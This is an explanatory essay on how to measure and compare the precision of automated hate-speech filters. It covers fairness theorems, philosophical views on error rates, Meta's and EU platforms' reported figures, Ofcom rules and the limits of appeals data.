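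Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online safety company Tuteliq, argue that removing harmless posts and missing attacks can have the same cause: filters judge a message by its words rather than by what it does. Suppose members of a group write 1,000 harmless posts, 50 of which contain a reclaimed slur, and other people write 100 attacks on the group, 40 of which contain the same slur. A filter that flags the slur wrongly removes 5% of the members' harmless posts and still misses 60% of the attacks. Ignoring the slur would keep the 50 harmless posts up but let all 100 attacks through. Flagging the group's name as well would catch more attacks but also remove more of the members' own posts. Either change reduces one error and increases the other, unless the filter gets better at distinguishing friendly posts from hostile ones.

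The researchers tested how well five openly available systems, from a keyword list to two recent language models built for moderation, could separate hateful sentences from harmless ones. The sentences were in eleven languages and included pairs that share a slur or swear word but differ in purpose. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less reliable than an individual native speaker.

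More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. If a service upgraded its filter, people who write in either of these would get little benefit, even if the filter's average performance rose.

In one of five systems, the same language had both the most false alarms and the most missed hate. The two errors can therefore coincide, but this is thin evidence that they usually do. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the earlier evidence on the two errors comes from different populations. Studies of false alarms have concentrated on English dialects, and studies of missed harm on languages with little training data. Their own test also compares languages, so it doesn't identify who wrote the text or show which groups within a language community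 bear the errors.

Some evidence from actual moderation supports this. AfriHate, a paper cited by Sabadin and colleagues that presents hate speech datasets in fifteen African languages, notes documented cases in the Global South of both a lack of moderation and censorship based on keywords taken out of context.

A low false positive rate can be a sign that a language has been neglected, because a filter that recognizes almost nothing in it will flag almost nothing. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated if they reported only false positives. That measure leaves out missed hate, which can have grave consequences where such languages are spoken. The researchers cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that found Meta's moderation systems had failed to detect and respond appropriately to content targeting Tigrayans during the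 war in northern Ethiopia, while Meta's algorithms amplified that content.

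## Whether unequal precision is unfair

If a service's misogyny filter is less precise than its race filter, a critic might say that the service treats women unfairly. The invented chat of 100,000 messages contains such a case. The misogyny filter has a precision of 43.3%, while the race, ethnicity and religion filter (the race filter, for short) has a precision of 60.0%. Each catches 60% of the hate in its category, so women don't get better protection in return for the lower precision. To get from this gap to a charge of unfairness, the critic needs four premises:

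1. The gap is a property of the filter and not of the test.
2. Lower precision means more wrongful flags for the protected group, in this case women.
3. Better protection from hate does not outweigh those flags.
4. The service could avoid the gap at an acceptable cost.

### Whether the gap belongs to the filter

Differences in category size can distort a comparison of precision, but they explain only a small part of the gap in the invented chat. If racial and religious hate were as rare there as misogyny, the race filter's precision would fall from 60.0% to 55.5%, still 12 points above the misogyny filter's.

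The reference labels could account for more of the gap. The misogyny filter flags 300 messages that are hateful in some other way. If half of them contain sexist slurs, and the annotators count any abuse with a sexist slur as misogyny, the filter's precision rises to 54.2%. Real audits have the same problem. The "intolerant" label had low precision in the Bluesky audit by Singh and colleagues, but nobody knows how much of that comes from moderators' mistakes and how much from disagreement over what is intolerant.

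If the gap survives these checks, the critic may conclude that the service flags messages for misogyny on weaker evidence than for racism. Economists have used the same reasoning to look for discrimination by banks and the police.

### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging lenders by how their loans turn out. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally qualified minority applicants. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain how researchers apply this "outcome test" to police searches by comparing hit rates:

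hit rate = searches that find contraband ÷ all searches

The share of searches that find contraband is calculated the same way as precision, with searches in place of flags. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the test suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

Knowles, Persico and Todd gave the test a theoretical basis in 2001. In their model, drivers weigh the gain from carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of searching. Both sides adjust until the hit rate equals the officers' threshold for searching, so a lower hit rate does indicate a lower threshold. Critics object that the model requires every driver to know their exact chance of being searched. Defending filter comparisons the same way would require people who post hate to know each filter's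 chance of catching them. Some people do disguise slurs to get past filters, but they are unlikely to adjust so precisely.

Without that assumption, the outcome test has a serious flaw because hit rates don't measure the search threshold. The threshold is how suspicious a driver must be for officers to search them, while the hit rate is an average over everyone they search, including drivers far above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would indicate discrimination, although the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

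The same thing can happen with filters. Suppose a misogyny filter and a race filter each flag any message with at least a 50% chance of violating its category, and that these probabilities are accurate. Each filter flags 1,000 messages, some clear cases and some doubtful.

| | Misogyny filter | Race filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages with a 95% chance of violating | 300 | 800 |
| Flagged messages with a 55% chance of violating | 700 | 200 |
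| Correct flags | 285 + 385 = 670 | 760 + 110 = 870 |
| Precision | 67% | 87% |

The 20-point gap arises because more of the possibly misogynistic messages are doubtful, perhaps because people use sexist insults so casually. To raise the misogyny filter's precision to 87%, the service would have to let through 625 of its 700 doubtful messages. It would then hold every message with a 55% chance of being racist but let through most messages with the same chance of being misogynistic. Equal precision would therefore require the double standard that the outcome test is supposed to detect.

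An outcome test can even misidentify which group is held to the lower search threshold. Simoiu and colleagues describe two groups of drivers, red and blue. Officers search 71% of the red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those they search, compared with 64% and 44% for the blue drivers. These figures could arise if red drivers faced the lower threshold, at 30% compared with 35% for blue drivers. The same figures could also arise if blue drivers faced the lower threshold, at 25% compared with 30% for red drivers, provided that guilty and innocent blue drivers were easier to tell apart.

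*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, a paper about LinkedIn, concludes that differences in average outcomes are not informative about whether a decision rule is fair. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) show that outcomes can be informative when combined with decision rates. They prove that if officers search one group more often and find contraband on it less often, that group must face a lower threshold for being searched, provided that the two groups' risks satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. This property requires that, as estimated risk rises, the ratio of one group's members to the other's at each level of risk always moves in the same direction. Roughly, it holds when innocent and guilty people are about as hard to tell apart in both groups. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately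 in data on lending, education and criminal justice. They applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

In the invented chat, the misogyny filter flags 1,385 messages, compared with 1,200 for the race filter, and has lower precision, so the combined test suggests that it uses a lower threshold. But the condition may well not hold for these two categories. If misogyny is harder to recognize than racism, a single threshold could produce the same pattern.

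A service can settle the question more directly than the police can, because its filters often produce scores. Its staff could have people label the messages that scored just above each filter's threshold. If 55% of each filter's messages in that range are violations, the two filters apply the same standard, even if their overall precision differs.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

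Some critics prefer to compare false positive rates rather than precision. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that the two comparisons usually conflict. Its example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported that, among defendants with no later arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, compared precision instead and replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

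Both could be right because the groups had different rates of rearrest, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova rearranges the definitions of the basic rates into one equation:

false positive rate = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. The next table shows this for two filters, each with 80% precision and 60% recall, in a chat of 100,000 messages.

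| | Category with 10% prevalence | Category with 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Violating messages | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Wrong flags | 1,500 | 300 |
| Non-violating messages | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| False positive rate | 1.67% | 0.31% |

Precision, recall and prevalence together determine the false positive rates in the last row. The service could bring both rates to 0.31% and keep both precisions at 80%, but recall in the more common category would have to fall from 60% to about 11%.

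Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have the predicted trait.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the trait receive the same average score in both groups.
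- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the trait receive the same average score in both groups.

An algorithm can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in both groups. A little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of a group that has the trait, y the average score of those who have it, and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal p, so:

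p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p)

If 10% of a group have the trait, x is 0.111 × (1 − y), and if 2% have it, x is 0.020 × (1 − y). Two such groups can have the same x and the same y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that an algorithm that approximately meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions.

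### Categories of content and groups of people

These results concern people in two groups, each of whom gets one prediction. A misogyny filter and a race filter look for different things in the same messages. Chouldechova's equation still holds for the filters because it follows from the definitions of the rates, but unequal rates don't have the same moral meaning here.

When COMPAS wrongly rates a Black defendant as high risk, that person belongs to the group with the higher false positive rate. When a misogyny filter wrongly flags a message, its author can belong to any group, and the race filter checks the same author's messages too. The rates of 1.67% and 0.31% therefore both apply to every author, rather than to two different groups.

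Prevalence also means something different in content moderation than in predicting rearrest. The prevalence of misogyny describes what people say about women, most of whom wrote none of it, whereas the rearrest rate for Black defendants describes what happens to the defendants themselves after release and may partly reflect how the police treat them.

The theorems apply more directly when one filter is used on posts by two groups of people. Suppose 0.5% of women's posts and 1.5% of men's posts are misogynistic, and a misogyny filter has 60% recall and a 0.8% false positive rate for both groups. Its precision is then 27% for women's posts and 53% for men's. A flagged post is therefore much more likely to be harmless if a woman wrote it, even though harmless posts by women and men are equally likely to be flagged. Meta's lower threshold for comments from the Palestinian territories also raised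 a question of fairness between groups, because the threshold depended on where commenters lived.

The claim that lower precision means more wrongful flags for women needs evidence about how many of the wrongly flagged messages women wrote. In the invented chat, the misogyny filter makes 785 wrong flags and the race filter makes 480, but only 485 and 400 of these are on benign messages. The false positive rates among benign messages are 0.50% and 0.41%, so the misogyny filter, whose precision is 17 points lower, flags about nine more of every 10,000 benign messages than the race filter does.

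### What philosophers say about error rates

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. It gives the example of a teacher who grades papers A or B in two sections of a course, and whose Bs are correct 80% of the time in both. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has the reverse.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
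|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Undeserved Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2 with an undeserved B, complains that his section's false positive rate was four times Section 1's. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that nobody has a complaint of unfair treatment if a disparity gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group.

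For Long, fairness depends on whether the decision threshold properly weighs the harm of each error. In the simplest version of his model, the right threshold is:

threshold = harm of a wrong flag ÷ (harm of a wrong flag + harm of a miss)

If a miss and a wrong flag are equally harmful, a service should flag messages with at least a 50% chance of violating the category. If a miss is twice as harmful, the threshold falls to 33%. Long would therefore judge the misogyny filter by whether its scores are accurate and its threshold reflects the harm of each error, not by its lower precision alone. If missed misogyny does more harm than missed racism, or wrong flags for misogyny do less, a lower threshold for misogyny would be justified.

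Long's argument is most convincing for someone who already has a bad result. But a woman deciding whether to join a chat may reasonably care how often its filter holds harmless posts like hers. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that supports her. They argue that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. If only breaking the rules justifies a flag, then women and men who write harmless posts should face the same risk of one. Under this principle, the misogyny filter would be unfair if it flagged women's harmless posts more often than men's, but not simply because it was less precise than the race filter. Long accepts that a high false positive rate can matter indirectly, for example when many errors in one community make each further error more harmful.

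Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that precision mainly concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful civil judgment. Similarly, given the misogyny filter's precision, a moderator should be about 43% confident that a flag is correct, but that figure alone doesn't determine whether to hold the message.

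Hellman instead compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If it differs between two groups, the system may be giving errors different weight for each. In the invented chat, both filters have a false negative rate of 40%, but the false positive rate is 0.79% for misogyny and 0.49% for race, so the ratio is about 1.6 times as high for misogyny. She considers such a difference a reason for suspicion rather than proof, because prevalence also affects the ratio. It should prompt researchers to check whether the data are biased and whether the system carries an earlier injustice into a new setting.

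With COMPAS, a false positive harms the defendant and a false negative benefits them. With a misogyny filter, a false positive harms the person who wrote the message, while a false negative mostly harms the women who read it. It is therefore less clear whom a higher ratio of false positives to false negatives disadvantages. A high ratio could mean that the service is careless about silencing people or that it takes particular care to protect women.

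Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness requires neither equal precision nor equal error ratios. He imagines people who each receive a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and then go at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads for every coin whose chance of heads is above 50%. Room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance and 8 with a 12.5% chance, and Room B has 10 with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, ten people in each room get heads.

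| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The program ignores which room people are in and uses the only relevant information, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, all except calibration within groups, even though heads is equally common in both rooms. By this reasoning, the misogyny filter may, like Room B, have more doubtful cases, and its lower precision is at most evidence of unfairness. Hedden would want to know whether a given score means the same thing for both filters.

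The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Hu's objection that an algorithm can't be calibrated for every possible group unless it is perfect. A misogyny filter might be calibrated for women's posts in general but not for Black women's. The entry also describes Eva's proposal that each group's average score should reflect how common the trait is in that group. In the invented chat, misogyny is slightly rarer than racial and religious hate, so its average score should be lower. The misogyny filter nevertheless flags more messages, which may indicate a problem, although the number of flags is not the same measure as the average score.

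Others think a coin example leaves out what matters most. Room membership has no history of oppression, as Hedden acknowledges, and it doesn't affect which coin a person gets. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that would show they are low risk, which he calls "evidentiary unfairness". Women who use a reclaimed slur among friends have a similar problem, because their harmless messages contain the same word as an attack. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes another reply to Hedden, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

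Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to make equal precision and equal error rates compatible by comparing matched people who differ only in their group. For the two filters, researchers could pair each misogynistic message with an equally explicit racist one, and match the harmless messages similarly. Any remaining gap would be harder to attribute to the mix of clear and doubtful messages. However, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex can't be neatly separated from the traits that go with them. If casual sexist insults are part of how society treats women, a matched test that removes them leaves out part of the problem.

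### Whether better protection outweighs the wrongful flags

In the example with clear and doubtful messages, raising the misogyny filter's precision to 87% would avoid about 281 wrong flags but let through about 344 more misogynistic messages. Many women would probably prefer the less precise filter if a wrong flag means only a short delay, but they might not if it means losing an account.

Hellman denies that benefits to some members of a group can cancel unfairness to others. She is answering Huq, who proposes judging criminal justice algorithms by whether they do minorities as a whole more good than harm. Hellman imagines an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Unprepared men who never took the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. Similarly, if a filter flagged women's harmless posts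 more readily than men's, protecting women who read the chat wouldn't excuse it.

Her argument is weaker in a chat than in a courtroom, because the women who post are often also the women who read. The same person may lose one harmless message a year and be spared dozens of hateful ones. The argument remains strong when the losses fall on a few people, such as performers who often use reclaimed slurs. It also applies only if the filter is unfair to them, and low precision alone doesn't prove that.

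Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups. For example, a precise filter saves moderators' time because its flags are usually right, but a service can achieve that precision by flagging only the most obvious misogyny, which leaves women exposed to the rest. Researchers studying welfare would ask whether women are better off with the filter on, and which women are worse off.

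### Whether the service could avoid the gap

Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its developers could improve it without unreasonably harming its predictions for the advantaged group. This principle applies better to comparing women's and men's posts than to comparing the misogyny and race filters, which both protect disadvantaged groups. But a service that could easily improve its misogyny filter and doesn't is open to criticism even if its race filter is no better.

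There is some evidence that services could do better. In the Twitch audit, Shukla and colleagues found that open language models had both higher recall and higher precision than AutoMod. But a better model might not close a gap between categories, because it might improve both filters equally. Raising the misogyny filter's threshold could close the gap immediately, but the filter might then miss too much misogyny.

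Hellman suggests two other remedies for unequal errors. One is to make the errors less harmful. For example, a service could send doubtful messages to a moderator instead of deleting them, which would leave precision unchanged. The other is to improve accuracy by letting an algorithm use traits such as race to determine which other information is relevant. She distinguishes this from setting different thresholds for people of different races, which she thinks US constitutional law would not allow a government to do. A separate threshold for misogyny differs from race-specific thresholds because it applies to every author.

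A filter that used the author's group could flag far fewer harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs, since people judge most posts containing slurs harmless when the author belongs to the group the slur targets. But the service would have to ask users about their race, sexuality or gender, or guess, and many people would reasonably prefer an occasional wrong flag to either.

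## How platforms and regulators measure precision

In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of Meta's removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, the figures were around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures combine every kind of violation, so readers can't use them to compare Meta's precision on racism and misogyny. EU rules require more detail, but they don't explicitly require platforms to report precision for each protected category. A platform could measure this by checking several hundred flagged posts per category.

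### Meta's method

Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company samples content it has acted against and has reviewers label each item again as violating or not. The estimated precision is the share they find violating. Sometimes two people review the same item, and a third breaks ties. The reviewers seem to decide only whether an item broke Meta's policies, so this is probably any-violation precision. A post that Meta removed as hate speech would then count as correct even if it was really bullying.

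In its example, Meta mistakenly writes that if precision were 98% to 99%, then 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating". It must mean "correctly", the word it uses when it repeats the figures further down the page.

The range in that example allows for sampling error at the 95% level. By the usual formula, a margin of half a percentage point around 98.5% requires a sample of about 2,270 items:

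sample size = 1.96² × 0.985 × 0.015 ÷ 0.005²

The range doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. Meta acknowledges this but expects the mistakes to have little effect. If 2% of the labels were wrong at random, a true precision of 98.5% would be measured as about 96.6%, well below the bottom of the range. Using second reviewers reduces this error, but enlarging the sample doesn't.

### How 10% and 0.1% can both be right

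Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. That sounds far better than being wrong about one removal in ten, but the two figures are compatible because Meta removed less than 1% of all content:

share of all content wrongly removed = share removed × (1 − precision)

Suppose people post 100,000 items and Meta removes 800, of which 80 were harmless. Its precision is 90%, and it has wrongly removed 0.08% of everything posted.

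Because nearly all content is harmless, the smaller figure is close to a false positive rate and can look good even if the filters are poor. If a service removed 0.1% of content and half of those removals were mistakes, it would have wrongly removed only 0.05% of all content. A small percentage can also affect many people. Meta counts hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million items.

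Quarterly averages can also hide brief failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very short time. Otherwise, the rate of mistakes stayed about the same.

### What one global figure leaves out

Meta's method page describes a single global estimate of precision, and the overview of its 2026 enforcement report gives one figure per platform. Neither breaks the figures down by policy area or protected group. The example on the method page refers to content actioned "for this policy", so Meta may calculate separate figures internally.

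A large drop in precision for hate speech would barely change a global figure. Suppose hateful posts account for 2% of removals, and precision is 90% for every kind of content. If precision for hate speech fell to 60%, the global figure would fall only to 89.4%. The rise on Instagram is also hard to interpret, because Meta may have become more careful, or it may have removed more content of a kind that is easy to judge.

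Meta has also changed how much it enforces. In January 2025, it announced steps to allow more speech, and by the third quarter it was describing a "more targeted deployment of automated systems". If software stops removing doubtful posts, precision should rise, but recall should fall.

Meta reported that the prevalence of violating content stayed consistent in most areas. It listed increases in nudity and violent content on both platforms and in bullying on Facebook, but none in hateful content. These highlights don't include the number of hateful posts Meta removed, so they can't show how far enforcement against hate fell.

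Stable prevalence also doesn't necessarily mean stable exposure to hostility, because prevalence depends on the policy and the reviewers. If a service narrows its definition of hate, some hostile posts stop counting as violations, and prevalence can stay level while people see more hostility. Meta attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labeled the samples.

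In March 2026, Meta said it would also use AI to help measure prevalence. If it did the same for precision, the AI checking removals might misclassify reclaimed slurs in the same way as the AI that removed the content, and the precision estimate would not count those errors.

### What the EU requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies that platforms must publish accuracy, precision and recall for automated moderation under the Digital Services Act. It applies to data from July 2025 onwards and sets out how platforms must break down the figures.

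| Breakdown | Status |
|---|---|
| All automated measures together | Required |
| Measures on the platform's own initiative, and those following notices | Required where they apply |
| Notices from "trusted flaggers", organizations with recognized expertise in illegal content | Required for online platforms |
| Official EU language | Required for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million EU users |
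| Each type of moderation system, such as a classifier | Required |
| Text, image, audio or video | Optional |
| Demographic categories | A description, "where possible" |
| Type of violation, such as hate speech | Not on the list |

Under the rule about separate systems, a service with four hate filters, such as Twitch, would presumably have to report precision for each, which could reveal differences between protected categories. A service with one hate classifier would report only one figure, even if that classifier was much worse at recognizing misogyny than racism.

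Platforms must also report how many items they acted against for each type of violation. Incitement against women has its own category, and a general hate speech category covers protected characteristics together. A platform must put each item in the most specific category that fits, to avoid double counting, so incitement against Muslim women would normally count as incitement against women and not as general hate speech. These figures count actions, so they don't show how often the platform was right.

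(The regulation also suggests other measures that platforms may describe, including the false positive rate. It gives "selectivity" as another name for the true negative rate, which is different from category selectivity.)

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, points out that the EU rules don't specify what evidence platforms should use to measure accuracy. A platform could count every decision as accurate unless it was overturned on appeal, then improve its figure by granting fewer appeals. The rules also don't require platforms to set a target in advance, so no reported figure can show that a platform missed one.

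### What the platforms reported

The first reports under these rules covered the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. The last column below, calculated from their data, shows what share of the tested items must have been violations if a platform's three figures all describe the same items.

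| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
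| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The formula divides the overall error rate by the number of errors per violating item, counting both misses and wrong flags:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The results suggest that the platforms measured different things. Facebook's figures fit a set of mostly harmless content, while TikTok's fit a set in which nearly everything broke the rules. A filter that flagged every item in such a set would have a precision of about 96%, so TikTok's 97.6% would be only a small improvement. Perhaps TikTok tested its systems on posts that users or software had already picked out as suspicious.

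Some platforms may instead have calculated the three figures from different items. Snapchat must have done something like this, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall can't have an accuracy as low as 84% on the same items.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its systems missed 99.85% of violations in user content. Its accuracy is still 98.9%, about what a system that never flagged anything would score. YouTube may have used an unusual definition of recall. Trujillo and colleagues cite the contrast with its recall for ads as a reason to question whether the figures are comparable.

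The precision that Meta reported to the EU, 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, is also higher than in its global reports. Both could be correct, because the EU figures cover automated measures while the global estimate also includes decisions by human reviewers, and the periods and regions differ. Someone who saw only one of these figures could misjudge how often Meta makes mistakes.

The language breakdown was incomplete too. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown. (The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, describing its figures as covering 22 languages in one place and as divided by country in another.) Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute because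 they would combine a filter's errors on Arabic posts in France with its errors on French ones.

Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision for a public database. In principle, these records should match the totals in the reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database contained about 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, compared with 150,000 in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

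Estimating precision from a random sample of flags requires a complete list of flags. Even a complete database wouldn't let outsiders check a platform's figures, because it would contain details about each decision but not the posts they would need to relabel.

### The UK's approach

UK law requires the regulator, Ofcom, to consider the accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias of any software it recommends for finding harmful content. Ofcom must also be satisfied that using the software is proportionate to the risk of harm. The same provision allows Ofcom to set out principles for accuracy and lack of bias but gives no method for measuring either.

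Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, recommends that certain services use software to detect previously unknown images of child sexual abuse, but Ofcom has not yet recommended such software for hate speech. For terrorism content, it also recommends "hash matching", which compares uploads with a database of known illegal material. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister explained that Parliament has 40 days to object (Murray, 2026). If it doesn't, Ofcom can issue the new codes, which will take effect 21 days later.

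Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on software that detects a broader range of harms. If hate speech is among them, Ofcom will have to decide what evidence of accuracy and lack of bias to accept. Its advice on separate powers to require detection tools suggests one possible approach. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom advised the government in May on minimum accuracy standards for those tools, favoring accreditation through audits and rejecting mandatory independent testing. Audits may work for tools that detect known images, but an audit of a hate filter would need to include posts whose meaning depends on context.

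### Why appeals are a poor estimate of error

Appeals seem to offer an easier way to measure mistakes, since someone has already reviewed the decision. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, was able to review 1,433 hate speech cases in which the platform had left a reported post up. It disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them (70%), according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

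This figure covers posts that platforms didn't remove, so it doesn't measure precision. It doesn't estimate recall either, because people and organizations choose which cases to send and probably choose those they expect to win. The centre disagreed with platforms in 45% of the cases it reviewed where they had removed posts as hate speech (35 of 77). That comes closer to measuring precision, but people who think a platform treated them unfairly are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules.

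An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts with a precision of 95%, so 5,000 removals are wrong. One in ten people whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, compared with one in a hundred people whose posts were correctly removed. Reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
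| Appeals | 500 | 950 | 1,450 |
| Successful appeals | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The true error rate is 5%, but appeals data could be used to support a much higher or much lower figure. A critic could conclude from the 34% success rate of appeals that about a third of removals were wrong. The platform reversed only 0.5% of its removals, so it could claim a precision of 99.5%.

When a platform doesn't provide the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user without reviewing it. Of more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, 7,378 were default decisions of this kind, mostly about suspended accounts. They show that platforms often failed to cooperate, but not that their original decisions were wrong. The centre reports them separately from the cases it reviewed.

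Appeals can still reveal a minimum number of errors. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a platform admits a mistake when it reverses a removal on the same evidence and under the same rules. There must therefore be at least as many wrong removals as such reversals. If a platform removes a million posts and makes 47,000 such reversals, its precision can't be higher than 95.3%. If it had promised 97%, it missed its target, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative.

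The conclusion would hold even if up to 36% of those reversals weren't real admissions of error, for example because the platform restored some posts as a goodwill gesture. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method on any platform's records.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't be used to compare protected groups. Suppose 4% of a platform's removals are wrong in each of two groups, but members of one group successfully appeal half of those wrongful removals and members of the other only a tenth. The minimum error rates are then 2% and 0.4%. The second group appears to have fewer errors only because its members appeal less, perhaps because they don't expect to win.

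### How to compare precision between categories

A proper comparison of filters' precision starts with a separate random sample of each filter's flags. If a platform draws one sample from all its removals, it will include few posts from rare categories. In a sample of 2,270 removals, a category that made up 2% of removals would contribute about 45 posts. If its measured precision were 90%, the margin of error on that estimate would be nearly 9 percentage points.

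The number of posts to check depends on how small a gap the platform wants to detect. For two filters with precisions p₁ and p₂, a standard formula is:

posts per filter = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

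| Precision of the two filters | Flagged posts to check per filter |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 |
| 90% and 88% | About 3,840 |

Detecting a precision gap half as large requires checking roughly four times as many posts. The Bluesky audit checked about 111 posts per label, enough to reliably distinguish 90% precision from about 76% but not from 85%. A platform with four hate filters has six pairs to compare, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by six, which raises the number of posts needed to detect a five-point gap from about 680 per filter to about 1,050. The total of about 4,200 posts is manageable for a company that can already check thousands of removals.

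A small service might not have enough flags. In the invented chat, the disability filter flagged only 500 messages. The service could check all 500, which would eliminate sampling error for that period, or collect flags for longer. But if it collects them for too long, an update might change the filter's precision partway through.

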